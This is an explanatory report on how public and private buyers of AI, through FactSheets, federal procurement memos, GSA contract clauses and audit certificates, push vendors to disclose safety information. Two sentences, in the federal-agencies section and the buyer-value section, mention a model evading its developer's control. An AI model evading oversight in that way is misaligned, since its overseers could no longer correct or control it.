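Kuehnert and colleagues scored forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025, some public and others restricted. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy and Technology, giving an answer 1 point for little or no relevant information, 2 for a partial response and 3 for a substantive one. Two researchers scored the answers separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed 19 people, nine on the vendors' side and ten at public agencies.

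Sixteen of the 39 forms got top marks for describing the product's intended use, such as helping to process building permits, and its limits. Seven forms gave a substantive answer about training data. Another 22 got the lowest mark, including one in which the vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". The other ten got the middle mark, typically for naming a kind of data, such as cities' old permit files, without saying which cities had supplied it.

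Vendors were no better at reporting performance. Twenty-one forms contained no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Some other vendors gave a figure that readers could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If nine in ten of the test questions were about opening hours, a product with that score could have got every question about permits wrong. No vendor reported results on a public test set, so a city could not compare two products or repeat a test.

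The coalition's request clearly increased how much vendors disclosed, since they wrote these forms because the coalition wanted them. It is less clear how much of the information was new. Kuehnert and colleagues did not compare these vendors with others that nobody had asked, and some of the answers may have come straight from the vendors' websites. The researchers also volunteered with the coalition and worked with its leaders. If that influenced them, it probably led them to judge the FactSheet more favorably, which makes their unflattering findings more credible.

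### Why the answers were so general

Many vendors treated the form as an advertisement. The coalition publishes completed forms, so a form may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor told the researchers that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Another wrote on its form that its system could "revolutionize government operations". Some buyers encourage this. A finance specialist at a small city said they did not care how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem.

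Vendors also worried about what competitors would learn. Public-records laws let people request many of the documents companies send to governments, and one vendor complained that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the federal Freedom of Information Act. Another would leave out its methods because "that's our edge". The worry is reasonable for the instructions and fine-tuning that make a product work, but much less so for a test score. Knowing that a chatbot answered 83% of questions correctly might help a customer a lot but gives a competitor little. Comparing the public forms with the restricted ones would help show whether making the forms public makes vendors vaguer, though the two groups of vendors may differ in other ways.

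People on both sides acknowledged that public agencies may lack the expertise to interpret even a detailed answer. In that case, a vendor that spends a month on a proper evaluation gains no advantage over a rival that writes "high accuracy". Unraveling requires buyers to mark down vague answers, but many of these buyers cannot tell when an answer is vague.

Some vendors could not answer the form fully because they build their products on models such as GPT-4, which they rent from a large developer, and they don't know what data the developer used. Several interviewees wanted the form to offer a standard list of common models, because "everyone is using GPT".

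Vendors say more once they trust the buyer. A privacy specialist at one city said a vendor had answered as well as it could because it knew the city was not trying to catch it out. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation, and relying on audits, pilots or testing to judge the product. This is sensible advice for a city, but an answer given in a follow-up meeting does not inform the public or the next city that considers the same product.

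### How far a city's question travels

None of the nine vendors interviewed had more than 200 staff, so the study is poor evidence of how OpenAI or Google would respond to an important customer. It better supports the claim that small buyers' questions seldom reach companies like those two.

Suppose a city asks a 30-person company whether its chatbot could reveal personal information that the underlying model memorized in training. The company can test its own product, but only the model's developer knows what was in the training data. The company can ask the developer, but as one of thousands of customers, it has little leverage. The city has no contract with the developer.

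The company can, however, attach the developer's system card. This gives large developers a reason to publish one, because a single public document saves them from answering thousands of customers separately. This demand for system cards may partly explain why companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher on the 2025 Transparency Index, and it is probably the most plausible way for small buyers to influence what developers publish. But the developer still decides what goes into the card, and a customer who finds nothing in it about memorized data has nowhere else to look.

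### What federal agencies must request

The federal government is a large enough customer to put its questions to developers directly. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies spend money, set the current rules in a memo of December 11, 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things whenever they invite bids for a large language model:

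- an acceptable use policy, which says what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a model, system or data card;
- tutorials, guides or similar help for users;
- a way for users to complain about outputs.

The card is the main source of safety information among these documents. Vought notes that cards often summarize a model's risks, the measures taken against them and its test scores. But agencies request the documents to judge whether a model is truthful and politically neutral, because the memo carries out an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

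An agency may ask for more if its planned use of the model justifies it. Vought's examples include the vendor's instructions to the model, the results of its bias tests, and its use of red-teaming to guard against bias. He does not tell agencies to ask whether the model could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network, or whether it might evade its developer's control. He says agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where they can.

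The memo doesn't require anyone to publish anything. Most large developers already have a public system card and use policy, so they can comply by sending the agency two links. The memo therefore supports existing disclosure more than it expands it. It gives a developer without a card a reason to write one, but only by the time it bids. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 without a card in July 2026, four months after agencies had to bring their purchasing policies into line with the memo.

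Federal agencies share some of the cities' problems. They often buy AI through resellers, and Vought accepts that how much they can then learn depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. His memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Some agencies have gone further than the memo. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers with the same title as the memo, gives them a contract clause that requires vendors to document known risks, limitations and ways the system fails. Vendors must also give notice before changing their safety policies in ways likely to affect the safety of the outputs. If the department asks, they must describe the red-teaming they did before deployment. If a vendor does not comply and fails to correct the problem, the department can withhold payment,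 which journalists and evaluators cannot do.

The Energy clause, however, does not apply to the contracts under which outside organizations run the department's national laboratories. It also does not define "known risks" or specify how much detail a vendor must give, so a vendor could probably satisfy it with the sort of general statement that fills many FactSheets. The vendor must give this information to the government, but the clause gives the public no right to see it.

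The Pentagon followed with its own guidance in the autumn (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, October 23, 2026). According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, vendors may have to supply model documentation and, for some purchases, information about training, evaluations and safeguards. Officials can adapt the contract wording to the risk of each purchase. If the Pentagon notifies a vendor in writing that an output seems to break the principles, the vendor has 15 business days to respond. The process resembles an SEC comment letter, except that the vendor's answer goes to the Pentagon instead of the public.

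### How one federal clause became narrower

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, so its terms apply to many vendors. In 2026 it published two drafts of an AI clause before finalizing it. In March it proposed that vendors disclose how they had trained their models and their systems' limitations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). Vendors would also have had to let the government use their systems for any lawful purpose.

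After industry protested, GSA asked for comments on a second draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that vendors would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. The June draft also included separate duties for model developers, which could have resolved the city's unanswered question. But Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* points out that some AI providers have no contract with the government and may not know that they are supporting a government contract.

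In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected to the revised clause. GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. The table shows how the terms changed.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Those where a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Those where the government is buying a product with a language model as a material feature, and puts its data into the model or gets data from it |
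| Companies behind the vendor | The vendor answers for all of them | Separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Truth and neutrality | Neutrality, with diversity policies named as a dogma | Detailed duties to be truthful and nonpartisan | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |

The change in the second row matters most for developers. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that GSA dropped the definitions of the four roles and the duties attached to them. Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The final clause largely takes that approach, so a developer whose model runs entirely on another company's servers may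 have no duties under it.

These changes show that even a very large customer has to negotiate its terms. They are weaker evidence that companies resist safety disclosure in particular, because many of the objections were about ownership, foreign and open-source components, and the rules on ideology.

The final clause contains one valuable duty to disclose safety information. A vendor must tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its outputs materially more biased or less truthful. Developers often update models without publishing a new system card, so the government could learn about a risk that outsiders would find only by testing. The government may also run its own automated tests, including for safety. But a hospital that uses the same model has no right to the notice or the test results.

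Vendors also have to disclose whether anyone has modified a model to meet a foreign government's requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. They must report a security incident within 72 hours, but only if it affects a model used in the contract and may put government data at risk, so the rule would probably not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

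The clause may still push some questions further up the supply chain than the FactSheet does. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that vendors remain responsible even when they don't control the underlying model, and advises them to require suppliers by contract to share the necessary information. A vendor that could lose a federal contract has a much stronger reason to press its developer for information than a vendor filling in a form for a city. How many developers agree will become clearer as GSA extends the clause. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, GSA was scheduled to add the clause to a major set of standing contracts on November 6, and a formal rulemaking will follow.

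### Questionnaires and certificates

Companies that buy AI usually start with a security questionnaire. A bank's security team might send a vendor several hundred questions about how it encrypts data, which staff can see customers' records, how long it keeps them, and whether it trains models on them. The vendor answers privately, often reusing what it told the last customer. To save time, some industry groups have written standard questionnaires, like CDP's for climate. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes vendors' answers to its questionnaire in an open registry, so vendors don't have to keep their answers private.

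Many buyers accept an outside assessment in place of answers to some of their questions. The most common in the United States is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the accountants' professional body. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add topics such as privacy or the availability of its service. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over several months.

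ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how an organization manages AI. To get a certificate, a company must show an auditor that it has, among other things, assigned responsibility for AI risks, assessed how its systems affect people, and set up regular reviews. The company chooses which parts of its business to submit. The certificate is evidence that the company has a process for dealing with risk. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and the certificate doesn't include test results, so two developers could hold the same certificate and sell models with very different risks.

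Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies often rely on SOC 2 and ISO certificates as a rough guide to a vendor's general practices. They add that no comparable certificates exist for how a model behaves, whether it is biased, or whether it suits a particular use. GSA's final clause may increase this reliance, because vendors can use certificates and audit material to show that they chose their subcontractors carefully.

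Most of the detail stays with the customer, as the table shows.

| Document | What a buyer can learn from it | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI FactSheet | What the product is for, and sometimes how well it works | Anyone, unless access is restricted |
| System card requested under OMB's memo | Risks, safeguards and test results, as the developer chooses to report them | Anyone, if the developer has published it |
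| Notice of weaker safeguards under GSA's clause | That a model has become riskier | The government |
| Security questionnaire | How the vendor protects the buyer's data | The buyer |
| SOC 2 report | Whether an accounting firm found problems with the vendor's controls | Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | That the vendor has a process for managing AI risks | Anyone, but not the auditor's detailed findings |

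Tomei, Jain and Franklin argue in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) for relying on buyers, partly because audits offer a middle way between secrecy and full publication. An auditor can examine proprietary material and tell everyone else whether the company passed. They add that companies usually make audits and certificates public, which gives companies a reason to improve. For SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, however, companies mostly disclose only that they passed. That doesn't help buyers choose between large vendors once nearly all of them have passed.

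### What a buyer will pay to know

Tomei and colleagues argue that buyers have a financial reason to demand safety information because uncertainty about AI makes it less valuable to them. They express the value of an AI investment as

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

where E(X) is the return the buyer expects, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that uncertainty.

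Suppose a bank expects to gain $10 million from a customer-service chatbot. The possible results vary widely, with σ at $6 million, and λ is 0.5, so the chatbot is worth $7 million to the bank. If the vendor provides good evidence of how often the chatbot gives customers wrong information, and this reduces σ to $2 million without changing the expected gain, the value rises to $9 million. The bank should be willing to pay up to $2 million more for the chatbot with that evidence.

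Evidence about whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon would hardly change the bank's σ, because most of the harm would fall on others. By the same formula, the bank would pay almost nothing for that evidence. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect society. Buyers do have some interest in severe risks, since a developer that loses control of a model may have to withdraw it, leaving its customers to find another. But buyers can reduce that risk by signing up a second supplier, without learning anything about the first one's safety tests.

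Buyers may also prefer a guarantee to information. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities (promises to cover their losses) to keep sales up. Such a promise is informative, like Grossman's warranties, but it also gives the buyer less reason to ask for test results.

### Does a contract buy more than a general answer?

The case that procurement can increase disclosure is strongest where a vendor would lose money by staying vague. The Energy Department can withhold payment, and GSA's vendors must report weaker safeguards by a deadline. A vendor in the FactSheet study said that sharing more had brought it better opportunities with state and local governments, and some developers said customers' questions had led them to take part in the 2024 Transparency Index. These statements are more useful than a general claim about incentives, although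 vendors have an interest in appearing open.

In the FactSheets, by contrast, most vendors disclosed little about their data or tests, even though a sale was also potentially at stake. One would expect this if vendors rarely lose a sale over a vague answer. The federal rules are too new to show whether stronger penalties increase disclosure. They will probably work best where officials ask for specific information and can recognize a good answer. Vought's memo allows agencies to consider vendors' disclosures when comparing bids, provided they say so in advance. An agency could therefore give a higher score to a vendor that reports its test results in full, and the vendor would know before bidding that disclosure would help.

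The GovAI Coalition could find out with fairly little effort how much the wording of a question affects vendors' answers. It could send its current question about performance to a random half of new vendors, and ask the rest how many test cases they used, who wrote them, and what share the product got right. If the second group gave more numbers, the buyers' wording would be partly responsible for vague answers. If it did not, cities would have good reason to spend less time on forms and more on testing the products themselves.

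Even if vendors gave buyers better answers, the public might not get to read them. Vendors are cautious about what they publish but can be frank with individual customers in confidence. A buyer could ask for a public document with test results and known failures, and a private one with the prompts and methods that a competitor could copy. The fears vendors have stated would justify keeping only the private one secret.
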